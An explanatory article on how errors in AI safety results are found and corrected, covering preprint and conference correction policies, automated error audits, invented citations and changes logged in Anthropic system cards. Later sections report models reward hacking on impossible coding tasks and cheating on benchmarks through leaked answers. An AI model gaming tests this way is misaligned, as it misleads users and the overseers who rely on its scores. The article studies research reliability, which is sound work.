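# How errors in prominent AI safety results are found and corrected

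## What counts as an error, and what counts as a correction?

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause harm and how people might prevent it. Much of it is measurement. Researchers test whether a model deceives its users, whether it can help someone break into a computer network, or how long a task it can finish unaided, and publish the results as scores, charts and written findings. They work in universities, independent institutes and the companies that build the models, which the field calls labs. Other researchers build on the results, and labs cite them when they release a model, so a wrong number can be widely repeated before anyone checks it.

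When a journal article contains a mistake, the journal's editor can publish a correction, but much safety work never reaches a journal. It appears as a preprint, a conference paper, a blog post or a document on a lab's own website, and only the lab can correct the last two.

To be countable, an error must have a right answer that someone can check. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used this criterion in *To Err Is Human*, where they looked for mistakes in 2,500 AI papers with a language model. They counted wrong calculations, incorrect formulas, contradictions and mismatches between a paper's claims and its results, but not grammar, surface typos or judgements about novelty, importance or writing quality. They also separated substantive errors, such as an invalid proof, from others, such as a reference to the wrong equation number. An error was substantive if it could change a result,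 alter how a reader interprets it or confuse a typical reader in a way that is not obvious.

### The kinds of error

Errors enter at different stages of the work, and the stage affects who is able to notice them.

A reporting error is a wrong number, label, caption, quotation or description of work that the researchers may have done correctly. Bianchi and colleagues cite a 2018 conference paper whose text said a dataset held 30 million pairs, when it holds about 0.3 million. The experiment may have been sound, but the human reviewer still rated the mistake substantive because it could mislead readers about how much data the authors had.

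In a figure error, the chart does not match its own data. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out an example from OpenAI's August 2025 launch of GPT-5. On a slide comparing how often models deceive, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4. Another slide gave 69.1% and 30.8% bars of the same height. Mislabelled axes are also figure errors. *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, a LessWrong post, discusses a plot that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview. The caption reads "Dishonesty rate" and the new model scores highest, at 80.0%, but the title and context suggest that the plot shows honesty. The post suggests a labelling slip, which would mean that the caption reverses the finding, but only someone with the underlying data could confirm this.

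Statistical errors are mistakes in a formula or an analysis. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), an influential OpenAI paper on training language models from people's preferences, presented a formula as exact for the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between a model's ordinary answers and its "best-of-n" answers, which are chosen by drawing n answers and keeping the best. Later work showed that the formula is only a loose upper bound, so the true divergence can be smaller. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) list several studies that relied on the formula. They knew of nobody who had checked whether the correct calculation changes the original results, and it may not.

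A code error is a fault in the software that runs or scores an experiment. For example, if a scoring script counts a model's refusals as correct answers, every score it produces will be wrong, and readers won't be able to see the fault in the published paper. *Corrections and Version Control*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), lists coding problems as one cause of inaccuracies that run through an entire article. A test-data error is a fault in the test itself. If the answer key for a multiple-choice test gives the wrong option, a model that answers correctly loses the point even though the code runs as intended.

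Reports of citation errors have become more common since researchers began writing with language models. The organisers of the 2026 Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference found more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent literature. Software flagged the references and people then confirmed each one. An invented reference is clearly an error, but by itself it is weak evidence about whether the paper's experiments are sound.

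### Disputes about method

A disagreement over how researchers should have designed a study does not count as an error. The ICMJE says that matters of debate and evolving methods "are not errors" and belong in letters or new papers.

In the argument over "model collapse", for example, a 2024 *Nature* paper and several conference papers held that generative models will degrade quickly as developers train them on the output of earlier models. Critics answered that these studies trained each new model only on output from the one before it, and that models show little or no degradation when trained on a more realistic mix of real and synthetic data. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom wrote the critiques, grant that rapid degradation follows from the studies' assumption about training data, so they dispute the assumption rather than a calculation.

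Published criticism does not always separate checkable errors from matters of judgement. In one case collected by Schaeffer and colleagues, a critic argues that a theorem in a prize-winning 2022 paper on privacy assumes more than it proves, which a competent reader can check line by line. In another, a critic argues that a prize-winning 2023 paper added nothing to work from eight years earlier, which is partly a judgement about what counts as new.

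### Where results appear, and who can change them

A preprint is a paper that its authors post online without waiting for peer review, usually on a server called arXiv. Normally only the authors change it. According to *To replace an article*, one of the server's help pages, any change to an announced paper creates a new numbered version, and the earlier versions stay public. Edits that an author makes before the announcement leave no trace. Authors should also state what they changed, since readers who find no reason "will generally assume the worst". An erratum can go at the end of the new version or directly into the text, according to *Submission Version Availability*. Authors who no longer stand behind a paper can withdraw it, which *Withdrawing an article* says creates a new version that displays the reason and offers no download, though the full text of earlier versions remains available.

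arXiv's moderators can force a correction but seldom do. *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) put moderator-induced retractions and corrections at less than 0.1% of submissions and noted that readers are usually the ones who notice a problem. So arXiv's record is complete but includes little explanation of the changes. The version number doesn't show whether a third version repairs a fatal flaw or adds two references.

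Conference papers are harder to change once the conference is over. Accepted papers for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) were posted on OpenReview, a website that hosts submissions, and authors could revise them until a deadline after the event. The last version then went into the permanent proceedings. PMLR, which publishes those proceedings, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that anyone with an account on the code-sharing site GitHub can propose a fix for a clear typo in a paper's listing, but correcting a mistake in the paper itself requires the volume editor's permission. ICML authors could also retract an accepted paper after the deadline for final manuscripts, though ICML had by then switched off the withdrawal button.

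Policies vary widely at other venues. According to *Requesting Corrections* (2025), the ACL's online archive accepts errata, revised papers and retractions, and links each to the original. By contrast, the engineering society IEEE says in a statement reproduced in *IEEE’s refusal to issue corrections* (2020) that each conference is a stand-alone publication, that the proceedings are a "snapshot" of what the authors presented, and that there is no mechanism for publishing corrections. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the largest machine-learning conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no way to attach an erratum. The PMLR rule and the ICML retraction option show that this is slightly overstated, but their main complaint still holds because both routes rely on the authors to act.

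How an error is handled depends on when it is found as much as on the rules. The ACL organisers caught the invented references in their final checks before publication, so they could reject the papers. The association later decided that these papers must go through the normal resubmission process. At NeurIPS, another large conference, an independent analysis found at least 53 papers with invented references after the 2025 conference had accepted them. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) says the board is unsure what to do, and that retraction and correction by the authors are both possible.

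Labs publish many of their results themselves. When a lab releases a new model, it reports the model's safety and capability tests in a document called a system card. Only the lab can edit its system cards and blog. Some cards include a changelog, a dated list of what the lab changed after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, records that a score was changed from 70.7% to 70.6%.

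A web page that the lab updates in place may have no such list. After the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI put corrected charts into its blog post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained on Reddit that staff had botched the bar charts overnight and got numbers wrong on another slide, as Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* reported. A year later, OpenAI changed its announcement of GPT-6 Astra with less explanation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reconstructed the edits from internet archive snapshots. The page gave the model's hallucination rate, meaning how often it makes things up, as 4.2% on the afternoon of September 3, 2% by 5:20 p.m., and 4.2% again by the time Forlini's article appeared the next day. Scores for rival models also changed, some down and some up.

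OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations carry a few percentage points of noise, depending on the exact version of the model and the software around it, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. This explanation is plausible, which makes the case hard to classify. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 5.5% to 11.5% on a hacking test, and OpenAI then said that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. Both numbers may have been calculated correctly. A score like this becomes a reporting error when it comes from a different set-up than the one described on the page, and readers can only tell if the page describes the set-up.

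### The forms a correction can take

An erratum is a formal notice that corrects a published paper without withdrawing it. Some publishers, such as Cambridge University Press in its *Corrections, retractions and removals for journals*, use "erratum" only for their own mistakes and "corrigendum" for an author's, but the terms differ only in who was at fault, so one word can serve for both. A retraction is a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper's findings. As an intermediate option, the ICMJE allows a journal to retract a paper and republish a corrected version if the error was honest and the underlying science still looks valid.

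Outside journals, corrections usually appear as a new preprint version or a changelog entry. These can be as informative as an erratum when the authors say what was wrong, but they can also give almost no detail, since nobody checks the wording on a preprint server or a company website.

A silent edit is a change made without a notice. Journals make them too, and researchers who study journals call them stealth corrections. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) documented 131 affected articles, and its follow-up, *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026), brought the total to 163. *Academ-AI* (2024) records articles from which the phrase "Regenerate response", a chatbot button label, was removed without a formal correction. Some edits were more serious. In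 three Elsevier articles, someone replaced an image without notice, and the articles were retracted 4 to 12 months after readers spotted the swap.

Nobody knows how many silent edits there are. A reader can find one only by noticing that two copies of the same document differ, and Aquarius and colleagues assume that their list covers a small minority of these edits.

### Why counting corrections does not count errors

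It is tempting to rank labs or fields by how many corrections they publish. The trouble is that an error has to pass two filters before it becomes a visible correction. Someone has to find it, and the authors then have to disclose it:

visible corrections = errors × chance of being found × chance of being disclosed once found

In a hypothetical example, Lab A makes 20 errors, finds 10 and discloses all 10, while Lab B makes 40 errors, finds 10 and discloses 2.

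| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 20 | 40 |
| Errors found | 10 | 10 |
| Visible corrections | 10 | 2 |
| Errors that readers never hear about | 10 | 38 |

Lab B made twice as many mistakes as the other lab but has a fifth as many public corrections. Both labs found the same number of mistakes, so the difference in their public records comes entirely from how many they disclosed. An outsider also can't infer how many errors a lab made from its public corrections. A lab with two public corrections might have made two errors and disclosed both, or made 200, found 20 and disclosed two.

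Corrections can also increase over time because people become more willing to make them, even if errors are no more common. *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* (Fanelli, 2013) found that more scientific journals had begun to retract papers, but the number of retractions per retracting journal had not risen. Fanelli concluded that editors had most likely become more willing to retract papers, and saw little evidence that misconduct had become more common. Similarly, a lab that starts keeping a changelog will show more corrections even if it makes no more errors than before.

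Even where journals have editors, many of the problems people find can go without a published correction or retraction. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* followed 243 biomedical articles with problematic images. By the end of July 2025, journals had corrected 55 and retracted 19, under a third in total. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 study that found a similar rate. Of more than 17,000 publications that readers had reported on the comment site PubPeer, 21.5% received a correction. A PubPeer report doesn't prove that a paper contains an error, so the 21.5% figure probably understates how often journals fix real errors.

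The chance that an error will be found is hard to measure, because nobody has a full list of the errors. Bianchi and colleagues got around this by inserting 90 mistakes into copies of five of their own papers, and their automated checker caught 60% of them. That figure applies to one tool working from the text of a paper. The chance also depends on the kind of error. Anyone watching a livestream can see that a bar in a chart is the wrong height, but only people with access to unpublished scoring code can see a fault in it. Public corrections will therefore tend to over-represent figure and reporting errors, and outsiders will have few chances to find other kinds when a lab releases little code or data.

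## How many errors do published AI papers contain?

Published corrections reveal only some of the errors in a field, so estimating an error rate requires searching the papers directly. Bianchi and colleagues ran the largest such search on AI papers. Their results suggest that a typical paper contains between four and ten checkable mistakes, most of them minor. There appears to be no comparable figure for AI safety papers alone.

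### An automated search of 2,500 papers

The checker first uses GPT-5 to list possible mistakes in a paper. A second GPT-5 reviewer then removes items that look like false alarms and marks the ones that are potentially substantive. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sorts the remaining items by type. Checking a paper costs less than $0.50.

Bianchi and colleagues ran the checker on random samples of papers from two large conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and NeurIPS, and from a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). They spread each sample evenly over the years.

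| Venue | Papers | Flags per paper | Papers with a potentially substantive flag | Flags per paper, first and last years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.49 | 23.8% | 4.1 (2018), 5.2 (2025) |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 4.68 | 30.8% | 3.8 (2021), 5.9 (2025) |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.28 | 36.0% | 5.0 (2022–23), 5.5 (2025) |

The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers (2,481 of 2,500) and a potentially substantive one in about 27%. The venue averages are a poor way to rank venues by quality, because the ICLR sample goes back to 2018 and the checker flagged fewer mistakes in papers from that time.

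Mathematics and formulas accounted for 54.0% of the flags, explanatory text for 31.4%, tables and figures for 9.3%, and wrong cross-references for 5.3%. Some of these mistakes would matter little to a reader. In a 2022 paper on robotics simulation, for example, the number of optimisation steps is 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table.

Other errors are much worse. A 2020 paper on optimal control contains a proof that divides one probability distribution by another. In the paper, the first distribution puts all its weight on a single action and the second spreads its weight evenly over a continuous range, so the division doesn't work. The human reviewer concluded that the mistake invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. A 2021 paper on neural networks for graphs claimed to prove that its method never gives two different graphs the same representation. The reviewer constructed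 two different graphs that get the same representation, so the theorem is false as stated.

### How far to trust the count

A flag is only a suspected error. Estimating the number of real errors from flags requires the checker's precision (the share of its flags that are real errors) and its recall (the share of real errors that it flags).

To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one potentially substantive flag. They divided the papers among themselves, examined all 316 flags, and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The false alarms typically came from unusual notation or from software that misread the page. In one case, the software dropped a square root sign and the checker reported the formula as wrong.

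The team measured recall using 90 mistakes it had planted in its own papers. The checker caught an average of 60% of them over three runs. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%).

These two figures allow a rough adjustment:

real errors per paper ≈ flags per paper × precision ÷ recall = 4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5

Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms and leaves about 3.9 real errors the checker found. Dividing by recall adds the errors it missed.

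The result is uncertain. Nearly three-quarters of the 2,500 papers had no potentially substantive flag, and the team did not measure precision on papers like these. Precision could be lower there if papers with serious flags tend to contain more real mistakes, or higher because a wrong figure number is easier to identify with confidence than a broken proof. The judges had also built the checker, so they had an interest in its doing well, and they do not report asking the flagged papers' authors to respond.

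The recall figure is less certain because it comes from only 90 planted mistakes. Chance alone could put the true recall between about 50% and 70%, which would move the estimate to between 5.5 and 7.8 errors per paper. Planted mistakes may also be easier to catch than natural ones, because they often contradict the correct text around them and haven't already got past authors and peer reviewers. Or they may be harder, because some required specialist knowledge, while many natural mistakes are simple slips. If precision were 70% and recall 75%, the estimate would fall to 4.3 errors per paper. With 90% precision and 40% recall, it would be 10.5.

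The share of papers with a real substantive error would be a more useful number, but the study doesn't provide it. The 27% figure counts papers with a flag that nobody has checked. In the 60 papers that people did check, they rated 86 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive and the checker rated 76 as substantive, but both gave that rating to only 62. Bianchi and colleagues don't report how many of the 60 papers contained at least one of the 86. They also found that people disagreed with each other about which mistakes were substantive, and they advise caution about the exact counts.

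Most of the confirmed mistakes look easy to repair. The team asked the checker to correct 240 of them. It proposed 207 corrections, of which 157 were right, so it fixed 65% of the 240 mistakes. The abstract gives this figure as 75.8%, which is a reporting error by the definitions used here, because 75.8% is the share of the 207 proposed corrections that were right.

### Are errors becoming more common?

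Flags per paper rose at all three venues, most steeply at NeurIPS, where they rose 55% in four years. Some of this increase may come from longer files, because NeurIPS began to require appendices in the main PDF only in 2024–2025, which gave the checker more pages to search in recent papers. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the NeurIPS analysis on the first ten pages of each paper. Flags per paper still rose, as did the share of papers with a potentially substantive flag.

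This makes a real increase likely, though its size is uncertain. The study gives a single precision figure for all years. If recent papers use denser mathematics or less familiar notation, the checker may raise more false alarms on them, and part of the rise would be an artefact. Checking a sample of flags from each year by hand could test this.

### Invented citations

The increase is easier to establish for invented references, because a cited work either exists or it doesn't. The best-known count comes from GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. It scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 references that the company's staff judged were written by a language model. Some are obvious, such as one whose first author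 is "Firstname Lastname", while others give a real paper the wrong authors.

GPTZero's list names 51 different affected papers, and the text above it gives the same number. The usual figure of 53 comes from the list's heading, and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a separate analysis of the same references, repeats it. Either number is about 1% of the papers scanned.

The NeurIPS board told Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, that even if 1.1% of papers have an incorrect reference because of a language model, their content is "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. This explanation fits at least one listed paper. Its authors told GPTZero that something had gone wrong when they generated the reference,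 and they supplied the real work they had meant to cite. The explanation is less convincing for another paper, which has 13 of the 100 invented references. Readers would have good reason to check the rest of that paper more carefully.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in the finding. Its report ends with an advertisement for the tool that flagged the references, and its chief executive told Goldman that ICLR had hired the company to check submissions. The company's own staff verified the flagged references. However, it published all 100, so anyone can look them up. Academic researchers have since found rates at least as high.

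*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security venues and found an invalid reference in 1.07% of the papers. The rate averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. The software compared only titles, so it would have missed invented authors on a real title. A team of 16 people spent about a month checking the 2,530 references it flagged and confirmed only 739 (29%) as invalid. The software's count was more than three times the confirmed number, which is a good reason to distrust any count that people have not verified.

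Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from four collections of papers. Some references fail to match a database entry for ordinary reasons such as formatting problems, so the team measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT and treated the excess as invented. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, with higher rates in computer science than in most other fields.

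That 0.39% is a share of references, so it is not directly comparable with the other figures, which are shares of papers. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match is a closer comparison. It rose by 3.6 percentage points during the study period, more than twice the 2025 rate that Xu and colleagues found. Some gap is to be expected, because many arXiv preprints never pass peer review and Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess rather than confirming each case.

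Conferences on language processing show the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three such conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Half of them came from the most recent event, EMNLP 2025.

### Checking the arithmetic and rerunning the code

Smaller audits have looked for errors in the results themselves. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) examined 49 papers on software that predicts which parts of a program contain bugs. The software can label a part as buggy or bug-free, and either label can be right or wrong. Most of the usual scores are calculated from the counts of these four outcomes, so a set of published scores is impossible if no four counts could produce all of them.

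Suppose 20 of 100 program modules have bugs, and a paper reports that its software predicts which ones with 50% precision, 50% recall and 90% accuracy. With 50% recall, the software found 10 of the buggy modules and missed 10. With 50% precision, it also flagged 10 modules that had no bugs. That makes 20 wrong predictions out of 100, so the accuracy must be 80%, and at least one of the published numbers is wrong.

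Shepperd and colleagues applied checks like this to 2,456 results and found 262 that were inconsistent. They could not check another 715 because the papers gave too little information. Sixteen of the 49 papers had at least one inconsistent result. Seven papers, including one of those 16, ran many significance tests without adjusting the threshold. A researcher who runs 100 tests at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five false positives when no real effect exists. Twenty-two papers (45%) had at least one of the two problems. The team thought this was broadly in line with similar audits in psychology.

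Some researchers might call the missing adjustment a fault of method. If only impossible numbers count as errors, 16 of the 49 papers (33%) contain at least one. Another audit, by Fazekas and Kovács, found a similar rate, with inconsistent scores in about 30% of 100 highly cited papers on medical image processing. The similarity may be partly luck, because the 49 papers were a convenience sample from an earlier review.

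Shepperd and colleagues give the total as 22 of 35 papers in one sentence, but their table shows that only 19 of the 22 belong to that group of 35. Two other audits of other people's errors also contain a wrong number, Bianchi and colleagues' in its abstract and GPTZero's in the heading of its list.

Several of the same researchers later audited a random sample of 101 papers on bug prediction. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) reports 427 issues, and only one paper had none. This result isn't comparable to the 45% figure because the audit counted some issues that aren't errors, such as a paper being behind a paywall or not linking to its code. Only 19 of the 101 papers linked to their code, which helps explain why errors are hard to find.

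When the code is available, researchers can rerun it. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, had an AI agent check 133 tables and figures in 36 papers accepted by the STAI-X conference. The agent failed to reproduce 85 of them, but in 68 of those cases it judged that the authors had nothing to fix or explain, for example because the data was private or a full run was too expensive. After human review, the organisers raised 20 issues in ten papers, including missing code, crashes and mismatches between the code and the paper. The authors responded before publication and the organisers closed all 20 issues, although full reproduction remained unconfirmed in some cases. So 28% of the papers had a problem worth raising with the authors, but some of those problems were gaps in the released material rather than wrong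 results.

A much larger exercise at ICML 2026 produced a similar percentage on weaker evidence. According to a summary of Abid's blog post *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 accepted papers. An automated judge found at least one "falsified or contested" claim in 23% of the papers. Teams working independently reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers later overturned some of the falsifications. Dong and colleagues describe one case in which the organisers withdrew a claim of error because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Corrections began on several other papers after their authors confirmed the problems. Until people have checked the remaining verdicts, the 23% is better treated as the share of papers to investigate than as an error rate.

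### The missing figure for safety research

None of these audits reports a separate result for AI safety or alignment papers (alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The large samples probably include some; for example, GPTZero's list has a paper on malicious images that can hijack AI agents. But nobody has published an error rate for the safety or alignment papers in these samples.

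*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) is the closest thing to a safety-only audit. Navaie is coding at least 30 randomly chosen alignment papers for good research practice. In a pilot of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Navaie coded the pilot alone, and the sample is small enough that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Even the full study will not yield an error rate, because it records whether a paper mentions a check, not whether its numbers are right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states that human alignment research contains undetected errors but does not estimate how many.

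The general figures are weak evidence about safety papers, whose error rate could be higher or lower. More than half of the flags Bianchi and colleagues counted were about mathematics, and a safety paper that reports how often a model deceives its users may contain little mathematics. Its most important mistakes could be in the scoring code or the test questions, which the checker was not given. The samples also left out system cards and blog posts. These don't go through conference peer review, which might make errors more common, but a large lab may have more people to check a system card than a student has to check a conference paper.

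## What mistakes have labs corrected in their system cards?

No one has measured an error rate for system cards, because the audits of AI papers didn't include them. The changelogs at the front of many of Anthropic's cards are a partial substitute. They leave out mistakes that nobody found or disclosed, but they show what kinds of mistakes get into system cards and how long they go uncorrected.

### Forty-four changes in nine documents

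The table below covers seven system cards published between May 2025 and September 2026, along with Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It leaves out other cards Anthropic published in this period, such as those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each bullet point in a changelog counts as one entry unless it only introduces other bullet points.

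| Document | Published | Date of copy | Age of copy | Changelog entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 card | May 22, 2025 | September 9, 2025 | 110 days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 addendum | August 5, 2025 | November 14, 2025 | 101 days | no changelog |
| Claude Opus 4.5 card | November 24, 2025 | January 27, 2026 | 64 days | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 card | February 5, 2026 | March 8, 2026 | 31 days | 9 |
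| Claude Mythos Preview card | April 7, 2026 | April 9, 2026 | 2 days | 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview risk report | April 7, 2026 | April 11, 2026 | 4 days | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 card | May 28, 2026 | June 19, 2026 | 22 days | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | June 9, 2026 | July 22, 2026 | 43 days | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | September 1, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 0 days | no changelog |

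A copy of a system card can't include corrections that Anthropic made later. The Fable 5.1 copy dates from release day, so its lack of a changelog doesn't show that the card had no mistakes.

The 44 entries fall into seven groups:

| What changed | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typo or formatting | 13 | "of of" became "of" |
| Number | 5 | A benchmark score fell from 53.1% to 53.0% |
| Figure | 2 | Charts named Mythos where they should have named Fable |
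| Description of a method | 7 | A "1M token limit" became "an unlimited token budget" |
| Description of a result | 4 | A model did best at "high" effort, not "max" |
| Safety conclusion or commitment | 3 | Alignment risk went from "low" to "very low" |
| Addition or update | 10 | A new section reported another benchmark |

Some of these classifications are judgement calls. For example, Anthropic changed the name of a benchmark from OSWorld to OSWorld-Verified throughout the Opus 4.6 card. The names refer to different versions of the test, so the change counts here as a correction to the description of a method, even though it looks like a typo fix.

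Excluding typo fixes and additions, 21 entries changed a number, figure, description or conclusion. Anthropic made 18 of these changes within 16 days of publication, two more after 29 days, and the last after 103 days. These delays look shorter than they are because most of the copies were made too soon after publication to include slow corrections. Every other copy in the table was made too early to include a correction that took 103 days.

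### A wrong number that reversed a ranking

The slowest correction, and one of the most important, concerned reward hacking, in which a model uses a loophole to meet a task's literal requirements without doing what the user wanted. For example, a model might write code that prints the expected answer instead of calculating it.

One of Anthropic's tests for this behaviour gives a model coding tasks that resemble ordinary user requests but are impossible, for instance because a piece of software is missing. The model works until it either cheats or admits that it can't finish, and an automated classifier determines how often it cheated. Anthropic runs the test once with minimal instructions and once with an explicit instruction not to cheat.

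The Claude 4 system card originally reported that, when explicitly told not to cheat, Opus 4 cheated on 5% of the tasks and Sonnet 4 on 10%. Anthropic corrected these figures to 19% and 7% in a footnote to the Opus 4.1 addendum. Opus 4 had therefore cheated nearly three times as often as Sonnet 4, rather than half as often. The error also made the instruction look more effective than it was. Opus 4 cheated on 51% of the tasks with minimal instructions, so telling it not to cheat cut the rate by a little under two-thirds, rather than the roughly nine-tenths implied by the original figure.

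The correction also changed how Opus 4.1 compared with Opus 4. The addendum gives six reward-hacking rates for each model, and both models average 18.2%. With the old figure of 5%, Opus 4 would have averaged 15.8%, and Opus 4.1 would have appeared to reward-hack more than its predecessor. Staff may have found the mistake while comparing the two models, but the footnote doesn't give the cause or identify who noticed it.

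The addendum came out on August 5, 2025, which was 75 days after the Claude 4 card. Anthropic corrected the card itself on September 2. For the four weeks in between, two published figures contradicted each other, and someone reading only the original card had no way to know that one of them was wrong.

Anthropic disclosed another error in the Claude 4 card in a second footnote to the addendum. Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Anthropic tests whether a model can help someone evade that screening. The card had shown the wrong scores for two of the test's five criteria. In the corrected chart, Opus 4.1 is still far from reliably meeting either criterion, so the error probably made little difference to the overall assessment. The Claude 4 changelog had no entry for the error by September 9, more than a month after Anthropic disclosed it.

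The addendum has a mistake of its own, in the caption of the table of corrected reward-hacking rates. According to the caption, Sonnet 4 is the model least prone to reward hacking in all categories, but in one of the two training environments its rate was 13%, compared with 10% for Opus 4.1. The copy from November 2025 still has this caption.

### Scores that didn't match their description

A score can be correct and still mislead if the card misdescribes the test. The clearest example, in the Opus 4.5 card, involves ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The puzzles are divided into a public training set, a public test set and a semi-private set that the benchmark's organisers hold back.

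The first version of the card said that Anthropic had trained the model only on the public training set. Anthropic explained in the changelog that it had combined the public training and test sets and trained on a new split of the puzzles. The card's chart showed scores on the public test set. Together, these mistakes would have led readers to treat the chart as a measure of how well the model handles unfamiliar puzzles, though the model had probably trained on some of the puzzles in that test set.

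Anthropic corrected both mistakes on the day it released the model. It replaced the chart with one showing scores on the semi-private set, as reported by the ARC Foundation, which runs the benchmark. Anthropic also wrote in the changelog that "all reported numbers" came from the semi-private set. That is consistent with the new chart but hard to reconcile with the changelog's description of the old one.

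The Fable 5 card had a similar mismatch. It described a change to the grading of BenchCAD, a computer-aided design benchmark, that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the tests behind the published scores. Anthropic corrected the description on June 25, 2026, 16 days after publication. The entry mentions no change to the scores, which may have been right. But anyone who tried to reproduce them from the original description would have used the wrong grading.

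This correction seems to contain another error. The changelog places BenchCAD in Section 8.15.4, but the card's table of contents lists it as Section 8.16.4. Section 8.15.4 covers the methods for tests with several AI agents.

The only correction to the Opus 4.8 card also concerns a test's set-up. The card first gave a limit of one million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Six days after publication, Anthropic changed it to say there was no limit. A model with more tokens can work for longer, so readers need to know the limit to compare its score with another model's.

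Three of the changes to the Opus 4.6 card came from better detection of cheating. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult expert questions, a new detection system found three more cases in which the model had cheated. Anthropic lowered the score for the version with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, the company handled the newly detected cases in two different ways:

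- For the model working alone, it marked three answers as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.
- For a team of agents, it removed the leaked answers and ran 11 questions again. Eight of the new answers were correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the team's answers as wrong, the score would have fallen by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Rerunning the questions is fairer, since the team could answer most of them without the leaks. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring of the single-agent set-ups, so the scores for other set-ups may still include some cheating.

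These revisions were small. Unlike the published reward-hacking figure, which was wrong, the old scores accurately reported what the first detection system had found.

### Changes to safety claims

Three entries changed what Anthropic concluded or promised about safety. The most prominent is in the Fable 5 card and concerns alignment risk, the risk that a model will cause serious harm by acting against its developers' intentions. On June 25, Anthropic changed the executive summary's description of this risk from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed assessment in Section 2.4.

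This correction made Anthropic's own product sound safer, so it deserves some scrutiny. The evidence suggests that the original wording was an honest mistake. Anthropic wrote in the original summary, preserved in a copy from June 13, that its assessment "remains that risk is low". But its April risk report had rated the alignment risk from Mythos Preview as very low, so "remains" makes more sense with the corrected wording. The mistake would also have been easy to make, because Anthropic often uses "low" for catastrophic risk in general. In the Mythos Preview card, for example, Anthropic described catastrophic risks overall as low and the risk from misaligned models as very low.

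The rating changed again with the next model. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic assessed alignment risk as "low rather than very low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The company presented this change as a reassessment. Someone who read only the summaries would see the rating go from low to very low and back to low in under three months. They would need the changelog to know that the first change corrected a mistake and the second reflected new evidence.

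Anthropic also revised its April risk report three days after publication. It narrowed some statements about future alignment risks to cover only failures similar to those it had found in Mythos Preview. It clarified that its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a system to find weaknesses) had tested one key component of its training monitoring, not the full system.

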